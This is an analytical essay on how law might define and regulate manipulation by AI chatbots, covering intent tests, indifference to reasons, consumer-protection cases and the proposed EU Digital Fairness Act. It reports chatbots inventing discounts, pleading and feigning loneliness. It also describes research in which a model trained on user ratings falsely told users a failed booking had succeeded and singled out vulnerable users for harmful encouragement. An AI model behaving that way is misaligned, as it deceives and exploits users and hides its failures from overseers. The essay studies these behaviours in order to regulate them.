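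The features also differ in how much outside information they require. Anyone can find flattery or an appeal to guilt by reading the transcript. To recognise a cherry-picked fact, a reader has to know what the chatbot left out, and to recognise false authority they have to check the credentials. Personalisation may be invisible in a single conversation and obvious in a comparison of two hundred. (Developers have since built tests around lists of such techniques, with problems of their own.)

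### Does a process definition depend on effects after all?

A company's lawyer could accept everything so far and still object that it changes very little. Bypassing or degrading someone's reasoning is an effect on it, and a claim that reasoning got worse requires a comparison with how it would otherwise have gone. The summary of Noggle's definition in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) makes the comparison explicit: the person's attitudes do not conform to the relevant norms "as closely as they otherwise would". The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues contains the word "likely" twice. The lawyer would conclude that a process definition only moves the counterfactual from the decision to the thinking before it. That thinking is harder to observe, since companies record whether a customer keeps a subscription but not how carefully the customer thought about it.

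This objection is correct about the wording, but it conflates two kinds of comparison. One can compare a person's thinking with how it would have gone in other circumstances, or with a standard it ought to meet. A belief in a nonexistent discount is defective because there is no discount, whatever the user would otherwise have believed. The first comparison is needed only to show that the chatbot was responsible for the belief, which is seldom in doubt when the chatbot invented the discount. The same is true of the selected truth, where a reader can see that the chatbot omitted the one figure that answered the user's point.

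Emotional appeals and pressure can't be judged by a standard as firm as truth. Judging a chatbot that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodnight, for example, requires deciding how much guilt is appropriate. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems can't have emotions or bonds with people, so presumably no guilt is appropriate. Someone less certain of that would have to decide how much consideration a lonely chatbot deserves. Where the standard is vague, the lawyer can ask again what the chatbot's message added to feelings the user already had.

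Defenders of a process definition can also reply that it only needs a claim about what a technique *tends* to do. A wet marble floor is slippery whether or not anyone falls on it, and a shopkeeper could not answer a safety inspector by proving that yesterday's customer would have fallen on carpet too. Similarly, a regulator could say that false deadlines tend to stop people comparing prices, or that appeals to guilt tend to produce compliance, without examining how any particular user decided. Experiments on other people can provide evidence for such claims. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research in which people who expected to feel more guilt were more likely to comply.

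This is a good reply, but it depends on what effect the techniques are supposed to tend to have. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found no consistent link between how often a model used manipulative techniques and how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. That result is a problem if a technique counts as manipulative because it tends to change decisions. It is less of a problem if the technique counts because it tends to make people reason worse, since someone can reason badly and still reach the conclusion they would have reached anyway. But then the supporting evidence has to be about people's reasoning, not just whether they changed their minds. For example, an experimenter could test whether people who face a false deadline look at fewer alternatives, or remember less about the terms they agreed to.

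Tendencies also vary with the audience. El-Sayed and colleagues note that anger sometimes makes people argue back, whereas guilt makes them more agreeable, and that human-like appeals work particularly well on people who want social connection. A chatbot's plea that it is lonely might have no effect on most users but a strong one on the recently bereaved. A regulator who kept narrowing the audience would end up with the individual user, as can happen with the average consumer in EU law. It is reasonable to stop at the group that the chatbot's own behaviour picks out. If it pleads only with users who have mentioned being alone, the plea should be tested on those users.

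A message's tendency to affect how people reason does not by itself separate good influence from bad. A genuine deadline hurries customers just as much as an invented one, and they may compare equally few prices in both cases. The difference is that the invented deadline is false. A workable process definition must therefore require both a fault in the message, such as a falsehood, a misleading omission or an emotional appeal out of proportion to the facts, and grounds for thinking that such faults tend to damage reasoning. That tendency is why a regulator should care about the fault.

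A process definition is rather like half of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It keeps the part about impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and drops the requirement that this lead to a different decision. It still involves predicting effects, but on people's ability to decide rather than on what they decide. "The user would have stayed anyway" is therefore no longer a defence.

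A definition that requires a fault in the message, instead of judging the user's decision, also avoids inferring manipulation from choices that look irrational. The encyclopedia recounts Sarah Skwire's complaint about a book in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe a range of sales practices as manipulative. Skwire suspected that they had started from purchases they considered irrational and inferred that somebody must have manipulated the buyers, which she thought showed contempt for the choices of people poorer than themselves. The hours alone don't show whether a user who pays for a companion chatbot every month and talks to it until two in the morning has been manipulated or just likes it.

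## Intent, training objectives and indifference to good reasons

Suppose the renewal chatbot offered the discount because someone had forgotten to delete last month's promotion from its price list. The user would read the same false sentence and might stay for the same false reason. Most people would call this a mistake, and would call it manipulation only if the chatbot made up discounts because they stop people leaving. So whether a false message is manipulative seems to depend partly on why the chatbot sent it. A human salesman would have sent it with some intention, but a chatbot may not have intentions, and the people who built it may never have thought about discounts.

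### How much intent manipulation needs

People can manipulate others without consciously intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents look like a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for manipulation if someone aims to get another person to do what they want and is reckless about the means. Small children also seem able to manipulate their parents before they can form an elaborate plan to lead anyone astray.

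The encyclopedia then describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases purchases or votes for a candidate. It could easily settle on choices that we would call manipulative if a person had made them. One response is that manipulation requires no state of mind. Another is that it does require one, so the algorithm cannot manipulate. Philosophers have also proposed intermediate positions, such as that machines might manipulate in a looser sense, or might manipulate if they operate without concern for how their influence works. A further possibility is that the algorithm might be manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation.

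A legal rule need not address the looser senses of intent, but it must distinguish forgetting a promotion from inventing one. The European Commission already accepts that a technique can be "purposefully manipulative" even if no human intended it to be. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) suggests that intent can separate systems that manipulate by chance from those that do so systematically to cause an outcome.

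### Three possible sources of the aim

The most familiar place to look for intent is the company's purpose. A manager may have told the chatbot to keep customers by any means, and a court can find this out from instructions, emails and sales targets. But many companies will only have wanted more customers to stay, which is an ordinary aim. One company may also have developed the model and another deployed it, with different purposes.

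Another candidate is the model's training objective. Carroll and colleagues say that an AI system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward or reduces its error during training. They warn against looking only at the formal objective, because a model trained to imitate internet text can also learn to manipulate from examples in that text. Not every incentive to influence people is bad. A program that chooses maths exercises is rewarded for changing what students believe, and it has to do so to be useful.

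*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example showing that an objective may reveal little about a system's methods. A recommender scores 1 if a user watches what it suggests and 0 otherwise. Half the users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the recommender can tell which from their past behaviour. Users watch whatever matches their preference, and they all watch addictive content. The recommender can therefore get a perfect score by giving people what they like or by always showing them something addictive. Someone who read only the objective could not tell which method it had learned.

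The remaining option is to infer a goal from what the trained model does. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that they are not making a claim about a machine's mind or moral status, and that this definition does not relieve designers of responsibility.

Training can make a chatbot indifferent to good reasons even if nobody intended it. A company that wants satisfied customers may train its chatbot on the ratings they give at the end of a chat, and the chatbot may learn to promise whatever ends the chat pleasantly. Nobody at the company wanted false promises, but the training rewarded them and the model makes them regularly.

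Carroll and colleagues treat incentives and intent as two of four dimensions along which definitions of AI manipulation vary. The others are covertness and harm. They describe ways of investigating each, and a problem with each:

| Dimension | How to investigate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Trace the causal paths from the system's outputs through people to its reward | The system may never learn to do what training rewards |
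| Intent | See whether the system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence on people | Researchers agree on neither a measure nor a threshold |
| Covertness | Test whether people understand how the system works | People may be wrong, and asking whether it changed them encourages a "yes" |
| Harm | Compare people with how they would otherwise have been | Someone has to decide which changes are bad |

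Of the four, only harm requires comparing how the user is with how they would otherwise have been. A developer can investigate incentives and intent before a model has any users.

### Testing for intent by changing the situation

Ward and colleagues define intent more exactly. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she would not want to water them. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still burn it down if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to collect the money, and the loss of the car was a side effect.

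In the renewal case, the chatbot could have replied honestly instead of lying. Suppose an honest reply were also certain to keep the customer. If the chatbot would then choose honesty as readily as lying, it lied in order to keep the customer. It also intended the customer's false belief, because it needed that belief to get the result. It did not intend the angry review that the customer posts a month later, because a guarantee that honesty would lead to the same review would not make the chatbot any more inclined to choose honesty.

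Ward and colleagues add two refinements for harder cases. First, someone may give to charity to help people, impress friends and reduce their taxes, when none of these reasons would have been enough alone. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that together explain the action, so they don't count the charity's newsletter, which the donor also receives, as intended. Second, they tie intent to particular circumstances. A spy sends false directions to lure a submarine into a minefield, but the message never arrives and the submarine wanders in by chance. The spy wanted this to happen but did not intentionally cause it. Similarly, a chatbot would not have intentionally kept a customer who stayed without ever reading its message.

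This definition depends on a counterfactual about the system, which is much easier to test than one about the user. Nobody can make a customer repeat the conversation with no memory of the first, but a tester can run the chatbot a thousand times with one fact changed. The tester could tell it that the customer has already renewed, or that the company is closing the service and no longer needs to keep customers, and see whether it stops inventing discounts. KnownLieBench made a simpler comparison of this kind. Models with no business reason to lie made almost no false claims, which is good evidence that the lies served a business purpose, whatever the customers would have done.

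The inference is less secure than it is for Alice. The definition depends on what the agent believes and values, which nobody can read directly from a language model. Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural version, but it matches the original only if the agent is "robustly optimal", which roughly means that it keeps choosing the best action as circumstances change. Language models are not that consistent. A chatbot might keep inventing discounts for customers who have already renewed, simply because sales talk in its training data was full of them. By this test it would not intend to keep those customers, even though what it told them would be just as false.

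Intent also doesn't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. A chatbot that truthfully describes a cheaper plan may be trying as hard to keep the customer as one that manipulates them, but it uses different methods.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, builds his definition on how the influencer chooses a method. An influencer acts manipulatively if both of these conditions hold:

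- It aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method.
- It disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk first called indifference to good reasons "carelessness." In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he explains that he changed the word to "indifference" because manipulators are often very careful. A fraudster who poses as someone's distressed child may plan every word of the message. But he has no particular interest in creating false beliefs and will use whatever method gets him the money.

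Defining manipulation as indifference to good reasons suits systems with no clear intentions better than defining it as trickery, since many trickery accounts require someone who means to mislead. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically adopts the most effective. The owner wants more sales and never looks closely at the winning version, which may be full of tricks. The owner did not intend to trick anyone, but also did not care whether the page gave customers good reasons. Klenk also allows manipulation to be understood in terms of function, so one can ask what a feature is for without attributing a state of mind to the software. For example, the function of a cancellation page that exhausts people is to keep them subscribed.

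Klenk's definition also allows a counterfactual test, which he says would concern the method of influence and not its success. The test is whether the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it revealed no reasons. For an AI system, he suggests comparing the actual output with what the system would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons to this user. In the renewal case, the comparison might be a reply that explains the current price, mentions the cheaper plan and links to the cancellation page. A tester could generate such a reply by giving the same model different instructions. The invented discount would be an obvious difference, but someone would still have to decide which smaller differences matter.

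An obvious objection is that the definition is far too broad. Klenk borrows Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks such arguments will win the election, and he thinks she is still manipulating them. By the same reasoning, a shop that publishes accurate specifications only because doing so sells laptops is manipulating its customers. Klenk acknowledges that many economic transactions would count as manipulation, and that all generative AI might too, which would make the definition useless for telling good uses from bad.

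He replies that manipulation, as he defines it, is not wrong in itself. Parents often steer small children without explaining why, and are often right to. Whether a particular manipulation is acceptable is a separate question. This is consistent, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because nearly every commercial chatbot would count as manipulative and the regulator would still have to work out which ones to act against.

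A better reply, at least for language models, is that they need not all be indifferent. Developers can train models to be accurate and to explain things honestly, and when that training accounts for what a model says, revealing reasons is part of the purpose of saying it. A chatbot trained only to retain customers is then quite different from one also penalised in training for misleading them. The politician remains a problem, since it seems odd to object to sound arguments because of her motive for giving them. But her indifference explains why she is worth watching, as she will stop giving sound arguments as soon as they stop working.

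Indifference therefore works better alongside a fault in the message than as a definition by itself. It also helps with the case of the forgotten promotion. A company that discovers the error and corrects it has made a mistake, but one that notices more customers are staying and leaves the promotion in place has become indifferent, even though the chatbot's words have not changed.

### What training on approval can teach

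Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how indifference can arise in training. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developer had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done. Without being instructed to lie, the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

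In another setting, which resembled therapy, some users would reward the model for encouraging them in things like drug use, and background notes hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to pick them out and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Someone who checked a few dozen conversations might well have seen nothing wrong. On Klenk's account, the appropriate advice was as indifferent to good reasons as the encouragement was, because training had taught the model to give each kind of user whatever earned a thumbs-up.

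The remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

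Williams and colleagues used artificial users designed to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how often it learns this from real users. A real example followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

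Later research has shown that a model can manipulate without such training. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Shen and colleagues found that AI agents with hidden incentives produced measurable short-term changes in users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations. But an incentive does not determine what a model will do. The models in KnownLieBench had the same business reasons to mislead customers but differed widely in how often they did so, a difference that must come largely from how their developers trained them.

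### What developers forbid in writing

Some developers publish rules for how their models should influence people. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". The 2025 text of the Spec counts psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of steering.

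Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, focuses more on the method of influence. The January 2026 version allows Claude to change people's minds with evidence and sound arguments, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

Both sets of rules would forbid a model from inventing a discount on its own initiative, and neither depends on whether the user changed their mind. They differ more over emotional appeals. An accurate description of emphysema clearly meets Anthropic's standard if it is relevant to the conversation. Under OpenAI's rule, it would also matter whether the smoker had asked for help or the model was pursuing its own agenda.

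In the renewal case, the agenda is the subscription company's, so a rule against the model having an agenda does not obviously cover it. OpenAI lets businesses customise its models within limits it sets. Anthropic's constitution lets businesses restrict what Claude does but not turn it against the people it is talking to, and specifically bars them from demanding false urgency.

A developer's written rule is evidence of what it says it wants, and a court should weigh the rule according to how much training and testing support it. A developer can reasonably say it was not indifferent if it tests its model against the rule and fixes the problems it finds, but not if it publishes the rule and never reads a transcript.

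### Whether the influence would survive being revealed

The constitution also contains an informal disclosure test. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The test is appealing because it seems to require only the conversation as evidence, but whether it does depends on how one interprets it.

One version depends on whether this user would have made the same decision if they had known what the chatbot was doing. This is still a counterfactual about the user, with full knowledge as the baseline, and experiments like the one in *DISARM* can test it only on average across users.

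Another version tests whether the message would still give the user any reason to stay if they knew the truth about it. Applying this test often requires no information about what the user decided. A discount offer would give no reason to stay if the chatbot had to add that the discount does not exist. A remark about a rival service's price rise would no longer be a reason to stay if the chatbot had to add that the rival still costs half as much. A real deadline or an accurate warning about smoking would give the user just as much reason to act if the chatbot explained it fully.

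The test works much less well for pressure that people can already see, such as the companion chatbot's guilt trip. Klenk repeats Anne Barnhill's example of a father who keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, even though he is pressuring her openly. In another of Klenk's cases, a woman who works in online marketing knows exactly why she keeps seeing ads for baby products, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

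Some harmless influences also fail the test. A chatbot that distracts a smoker with questions during a craving may work less well if it explains each time that the questions are a distraction. The natural answer is that the smoker can agree to the distraction in advance. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about someone who asks a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics.

A third version of the test is whether the company would be willing to tell customers what its chatbot does. Klenk objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence partly because this encourages people to blame victims for not noticing it. Asking the company to disclose avoids that problem. A regulator could require a subscription service to describe, in plain words on the cancellation page, how its chatbot responds to people who want to leave. Few companies would write that their chatbot makes up discounts,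 but some might readily admit that it pleads with customers nine times.

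## Laws that dispense with proof of a changed decision

A company whose chatbot invents discounts can answer almost any complaint by saying that the customer would have stayed anyway. Several laws make that defense irrelevant or require the company to prove it. Some ban particular practices outright. Others depend on whether false information was important to the choice, treat damage to a person's autonomy as the wrong, or shift the burden of proof to whoever exerted the influence. Lawmakers wrote these rules mostly with salesmen, letters and web pages in mind, and some fit chatbots much better than others.

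### Blacklists

Annex I of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. It had 31 entries in 2005, and the EU has since added more. A regulator that proves a trader used one of these practices does not have to show that the practice would have changed the average consumer's decision.

The ruling on prize letters in *Purely Creative* shows how strict this can be. One entry bans giving people the false impression that they have won a prize when they must pay something to claim it. The English Court of Appeal asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether a trivial cost, such as a stamp, was enough. The Court of Justice replied in 2012 that any cost was enough, even if the trader also offered a free way to claim. It reasoned that the psychological effect of news of a prize leads people into choices that are not always rational. Nobody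 had to work out how the average recipient would have reacted to a more honest letter.

Another entry covers the false discount in the renewal case. It bans falsely stating that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time "in order to elicit an immediate decision". It would be odd if a company could escape this ban by inventing the offer as well as the deadline, though a lawyer might argue that the entry concerns only real offers with false deadlines. The entry requires a purpose, which is easy to infer here because a made-up midnight deadline has little use except to hurry people.

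The list is less help to a user who hears nine truthful pleas to stay. It bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, email or other remote media, but the company would reply that the user opened the chat. It also bans telling consumers explicitly that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. The drafters had therefore considered emotional pressure in conversation, but only the kind a human salesman would use. A chatbot that says its makers will delete it if the user leaves is making much the same appeal. The entry probably does not apply, though, because the chatbot has no livelihood and the user is leaving rather than declining to buy.

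### Materiality in American deception law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out its standard for deception in 1983. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and if the misleading part is material, meaning likely to affect their choice or conduct. The FTC does not have to show that any particular person relied on the claim.

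This definition is close to the European test, because if a claim is likely to affect people's choices, some of them would probably have chosen differently without it. The practical difference is that the FTC presumes that express claims, and claims about important matters such as health, safety and cost, are material unless the company shows otherwise.

*Kraft v FTC* (1992) concerned advertisements implying that a cheese slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, although processing removed about 30% of the calcium. Kraft argued that the difference did not matter to buyers, much as a chatbot company might argue that a user would have stayed anyway. The appeals court upheld the finding that the claim was material. Part of the evidence was that a Kraft executive, after several warnings about the advertisements, had recommended leaving them alone because sales were growing, largely thanks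 to the wording. A court could use a subscription service's sales reports in the same way.

Materiality also helps the FTC to obtain refunds. In *FTC v Figgie* (1993), a company had made misleading claims about how well its heat detectors protected people from house fires. A federal appeals court did not require the FTC to prove that each buyer had relied on those claims. The FTC had to show that the claims were material and widespread and that people had bought the product. The court then presumed that buyers had relied on the claims unless the company could prove otherwise.

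The renewal chatbot made an express claim about price, so the FTC would start by presuming that the lie was material. Refunds could be more difficult, because if the chatbot tells one user about a discount and another about a fee that does not exist, the company can dispute that any single claim was widespread. The FTC would need the logs to answer. Nine truthful pleas mislead nobody, so the FTC would have to challenge them under its separate power over unfair practices, which requires a likely substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

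### Definitions based on autonomy

A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a bright "accept" button beside a faint "refuse". The California and Colorado privacy laws define it as a user interface with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". If a company uses a dark pattern to get someone's agreement to the use of their data, that agreement does not count as consent.

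This definition does not mention a different decision. A person whose ability to choose was impaired has not consented, even if they would have agreed on a fair page. But "effect" and "impairing" still imply a comparison, and California's regulations supply one by requiring symmetry, which means that refusing takes no more steps than accepting. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because its website required two steps to refuse advertising cookies and only one to accept them. The agency could count the steps without asking how many visitors would otherwise have refused.

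Under the same regulations, a company's intent is relevant but not decisive. An interface may be a dark pattern if the company knows it impairs choice and does not fix it, which is close to the indifference Klenk describes.

These privacy laws would apply to the renewal chatbot only if it talked the user into sharing data. If legislators extended the definition to subscriptions, the chatbot's invented discount would easily meet it, and its nine pleas would fail a symmetry rule if joining had taken one click. California's separate law on automatic renewals already does something similar. Since July 2025, a company may show a discount to a customer who is cancelling online only if it also displays a link for cancelling at once, so the customer can skip the offer.

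### Shifting the burden of proof

*Barton v Armstrong* (1976) arose from a struggle for control of an Australian property company. Its managing director, Barton, signed a deed that bought out the former chairman, Armstrong, on terms that favoured Armstrong. The trial judge accepted that Armstrong had threatened to have Barton murdered, but found that Barton had signed mainly because he thought the deal was commercially necessary.

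The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from New South Wales, decided for Barton by three votes to two. The majority held that the threats needed only to be *a* reason for signing, and that Armstrong had to show that they "contributed nothing" to the decision. The judgment therefore moved the burden of proof to the person who made the threats and changed what he had to prove. Armstrong would have lost even with convincing evidence that Barton would have signed anyway, so long as fear was one of Barton's reasons.

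When a user stays after hearing separate lies from the chatbot and the app store, neither company can show that its lie contributed nothing, so a rule that requires them to show this covers both.

The majority in *Barton* borrowed its rule from fraud cases, which are much closer to the renewal case than a death threat is. If a court treated the chatbot's lie about the discount as the company's fraud, the company would have to show that the lie played no part in the user's thinking. It might manage this if the user had pressed "keep" before the message arrived, but would be very unlikely to if the user had replied by asking how to claim the discount before midnight. For milder commercial pressure, however, English courts usually require people to show that they would not have agreed without it, so *Barton* offers little help to the user who hears nine pleas.

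Moving the burden of proof matters most where the evidence is inconclusive, as when a trial shows that the lie raised the number of users who stayed but did not double it. A user who has to prove causation may then lose, whereas a company that has to disprove it may lose instead, and so has a reason to produce logs that could narrow the range. The DSA Observatory (2026), an academic project on EU platform law, makes a related argument for reversing the burden in consumer cases, which is that companies can hide unfair practices in the design of a service. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, wants companies to keep design logs and run fairness tests, which would at least ensure that such records exist.

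Shifting the burden of proof could make an honest company lose because it cannot prove that its chatbot had no effect on the user's decision. *Barton* limits this risk by shifting the burden only after the claimant has proved the threats. A rule for chatbots could likewise require the user to prove a lie or another specific fault first. Otherwise, any disappointed customer could make a company explain why that customer had stayed.

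### The proposed ban on manipulative interfaces

The proposed Digital Fairness Act of November 2026 combines several of these devices, but Parliament and Council may change any part of it. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a timetable under which the Act would apply in full by 2030.

Article 10(1) would forbid traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". How this ban is interpreted depends largely on the word "otherwise".

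On one reading, the article contains two separate bans. A regulator that shows an interface is likely to manipulate people has proved its case. It has to consider economic behaviour only for designs that neither deceive nor manipulate. On the other reading, "otherwise" implies that deceiving and manipulating are ways of distorting economic behaviour. Since the 2005 Directive defines that distortion partly by a changed decision, the regulator would in every case have to address what users would otherwise have decided.

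Commentators already describe the article differently. Sibony and colleagues list it as an outright ban on deceptive or manipulative interfaces. *Digital Fairness Act Could Reshape Online Business*, a guide from the website software maker MainWP, describes it as a ban on using dark patterns to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour.

The structure of the new Act supports reading Article 10(1) as not requiring an effect on the consumer's decision. A company would probably argue otherwise from *Trento Sviluppo*, the case of the missing laptop, in which the Court of Justice resolved a similar ambiguity by looking to the Directive's structure and required such an effect. Under the new Act, however, Article 5(4)(c) would make any breach of the chapter on digital fairness, which includes Article 10, unfair in itself, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A breach would no longer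 have to meet the general clause's test of distorted behaviour. Article 10(1) would also add very little to the general clause if it required the same proof.

The reading with two bans is therefore better, but it makes much depend on the meaning of "manipulate". A court would have to choose among competing definitions, and a company would argue for whichever one its chatbot did not meet. Parliament could confirm the two-ban reading by deleting "otherwise". It could also reduce disputes over the meaning of "manipulate" by defining it in terms of faults in the message, such as falsehoods, that tend to impair people's reasoning.

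### Comparison with the Digital Services Act

Much of the wording comes from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation on online intermediaries. It bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". Both articles contain "otherwise", but in Article 25 the word introduces damage to people's *ability* to decide. Even if every violation had to involve such damage, nobody would have to show that a user decided differently. The Digital Fairness Act replaced the phrase about free and informed decisions with "economic behaviour", which made the counterfactual relevant again.

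In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros, partly under Article 25. Blue checkmarks had once meant that X had verified an account, but X was selling them without meaningfully checking who the buyers were. The Commission objected that this deceived users about which accounts were authentic. It did not have to identify anyone who had trusted an impostor because of a checkmark.

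But Article 25 rarely applies to a seller's chatbot. It covers only online platforms, which store and publish material for their users, and a subscription service that talks to its own customers is usually not one. It also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection law already covers. That exclusion takes most dealings between businesses and consumers, including the renewal case, outside Article 25. Article 10 of the new proposal would apply to every trader with an online interface.

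On platforms, the Digital Fairness Act and the Digital Services Act could defer to each other. Busch and colleagues report that the Digital Fairness Act would give way where the two overlap, while Article 25 of the Digital Services Act gives way to the Directive that the new Act would replace. The European Commission proposes to read references to the old Directive as references to the new Act, so Article 25 would then give way to the new Act. The sensible conclusion is that Article 25 does not cover these practices, so there is no overlap and the new Act applies. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) asks for the relationship to be clarified, and a sentence in the final text would be safer than leaving a company to argue that neither law binds it.

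### A list written for buttons and timers

A chatbot's app or website is clearly an online interface, because existing EU laws define the term to include almost any software. It is less clear whether the sentences a chatbot generates are part of the interface or content that appears in it. A company could argue that the interface it designed was only a text box and a "send" button, both of them fair, and that the conversation was content.

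That argument would leave a strange gap, because a user who cancels by typing to a chatbot uses the conversation as they would use menus and buttons on a web page. The proposal also covers *operating* an interface, and a company operates its chatbot by choosing the model and writing its instructions. Legislators could remove the doubt by mentioning generated dialogue in Article 10.

Article 10(2) refers to a new blacklist of ten deceptive designs. Most of the entries, as MainWP summarises them, have an obvious equivalent in conversation:

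| Design on the proposed list | What a chatbot might do |
|---|---|
| False claims about availability or popularity | Say that only three places remain on a plan with no limit |
| Persistent statements that suggest scarcity | Mention tonight's deadline in every reply |
| Defaults or inferred consent to extra purchases | Treat "fine, whatever" as agreement to an add-on |
| Making refusal look like the wrong choice | Reply "so you'd rather give up on your health?" |
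| A false impression that there is no alternative | Say that a user can pause but not cancel |
| Repeated requests to change a choice already made | Plead nine times |
| Misleading or ambiguous wording of choices | Ask "shall I not go ahead with ending your plan?" |
| Price or contract length given less prominence | Put the twelve-month term at the end of a long reply |
| False notifications | Announce an urgent message that does not exist |
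| Disproportionately difficult refusal | Require answers to fifteen questions before cancelling |

The list would help most with the pleas, which the transactional-decision test and the old blacklist both handle badly. A regulator would only have to decide whether the requests were persistent and whether the user had already chosen. The new entries are less useful against the false discount. The first concerns the product's availability, which was never in doubt, and the second extends to promotional offers but requires persistence. A regulator would do better to use the old entry on false time limits, which the proposal keeps.

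Some conversational moves fit none of the ten entries. Examples are flattery that the user welcomes and a truthful remark that a rival has raised its price, made without mentioning that the rival is still cheaper. A companion chatbot that says it will be lonely when a user goes to bed might be making refusal look like the wrong choice, but that entry covers only refusing to buy or to continue a supply, and the user is doing neither. EDRi had asked for a ban on "emotionally manipulative framing", which would cover the chatbot's plea but would also leave a charity unsure how sad a true story its chatbot may tell.

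Article 10(3) would let the Commission add or change entries in the blacklist's section on digital designs by delegated act, which does not require a new law. The Commission could therefore add feigned loneliness once regulators had seen enough cases of it. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist. A post on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over the power's limits, because EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for Parliament and Council. A company facing a newly added ban would argue that outlawing a form of conversation is one of those essential elements.

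The rest of the proposal would change the renewal case more simply. The European Commission wants every online subscription to have a termination button, and *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* (Kitson, 2026) reports that customers could also insist on reaching a human. A mandatory button would give courts an obvious baseline. If the law entitled every customer to leave in a few clicks, a company could hardly compare its chatbot with silence or a long phone queue.

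For companions, Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including certain interactions with AI. It applies if the company intended this effect or could reasonably have foreseen it, so nobody has to prove what a particular user would otherwise have done. However, the remedy is only that users can turn the feature off. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. She also worries that companies accused of manipulation will cite the off switch as a defence. An off switch makes little sense for guilt-tripping, since few people would choose in advance to allow it.

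### Companion chatbots in American state law

Some American states have laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires regular reminders that the companion is not human and a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but does not list manipulative techniques. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, takes a similar approach and also requires companies to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break. An earlier draft would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

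Washington State went further in 2026 with House Bill 2225, which takes effect in January 2027. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors. Examples include excessive praise meant to create attachment, feigned loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave, encouragement to withdraw from family and friends, and requests to spend money presented as necessary to the relationship.

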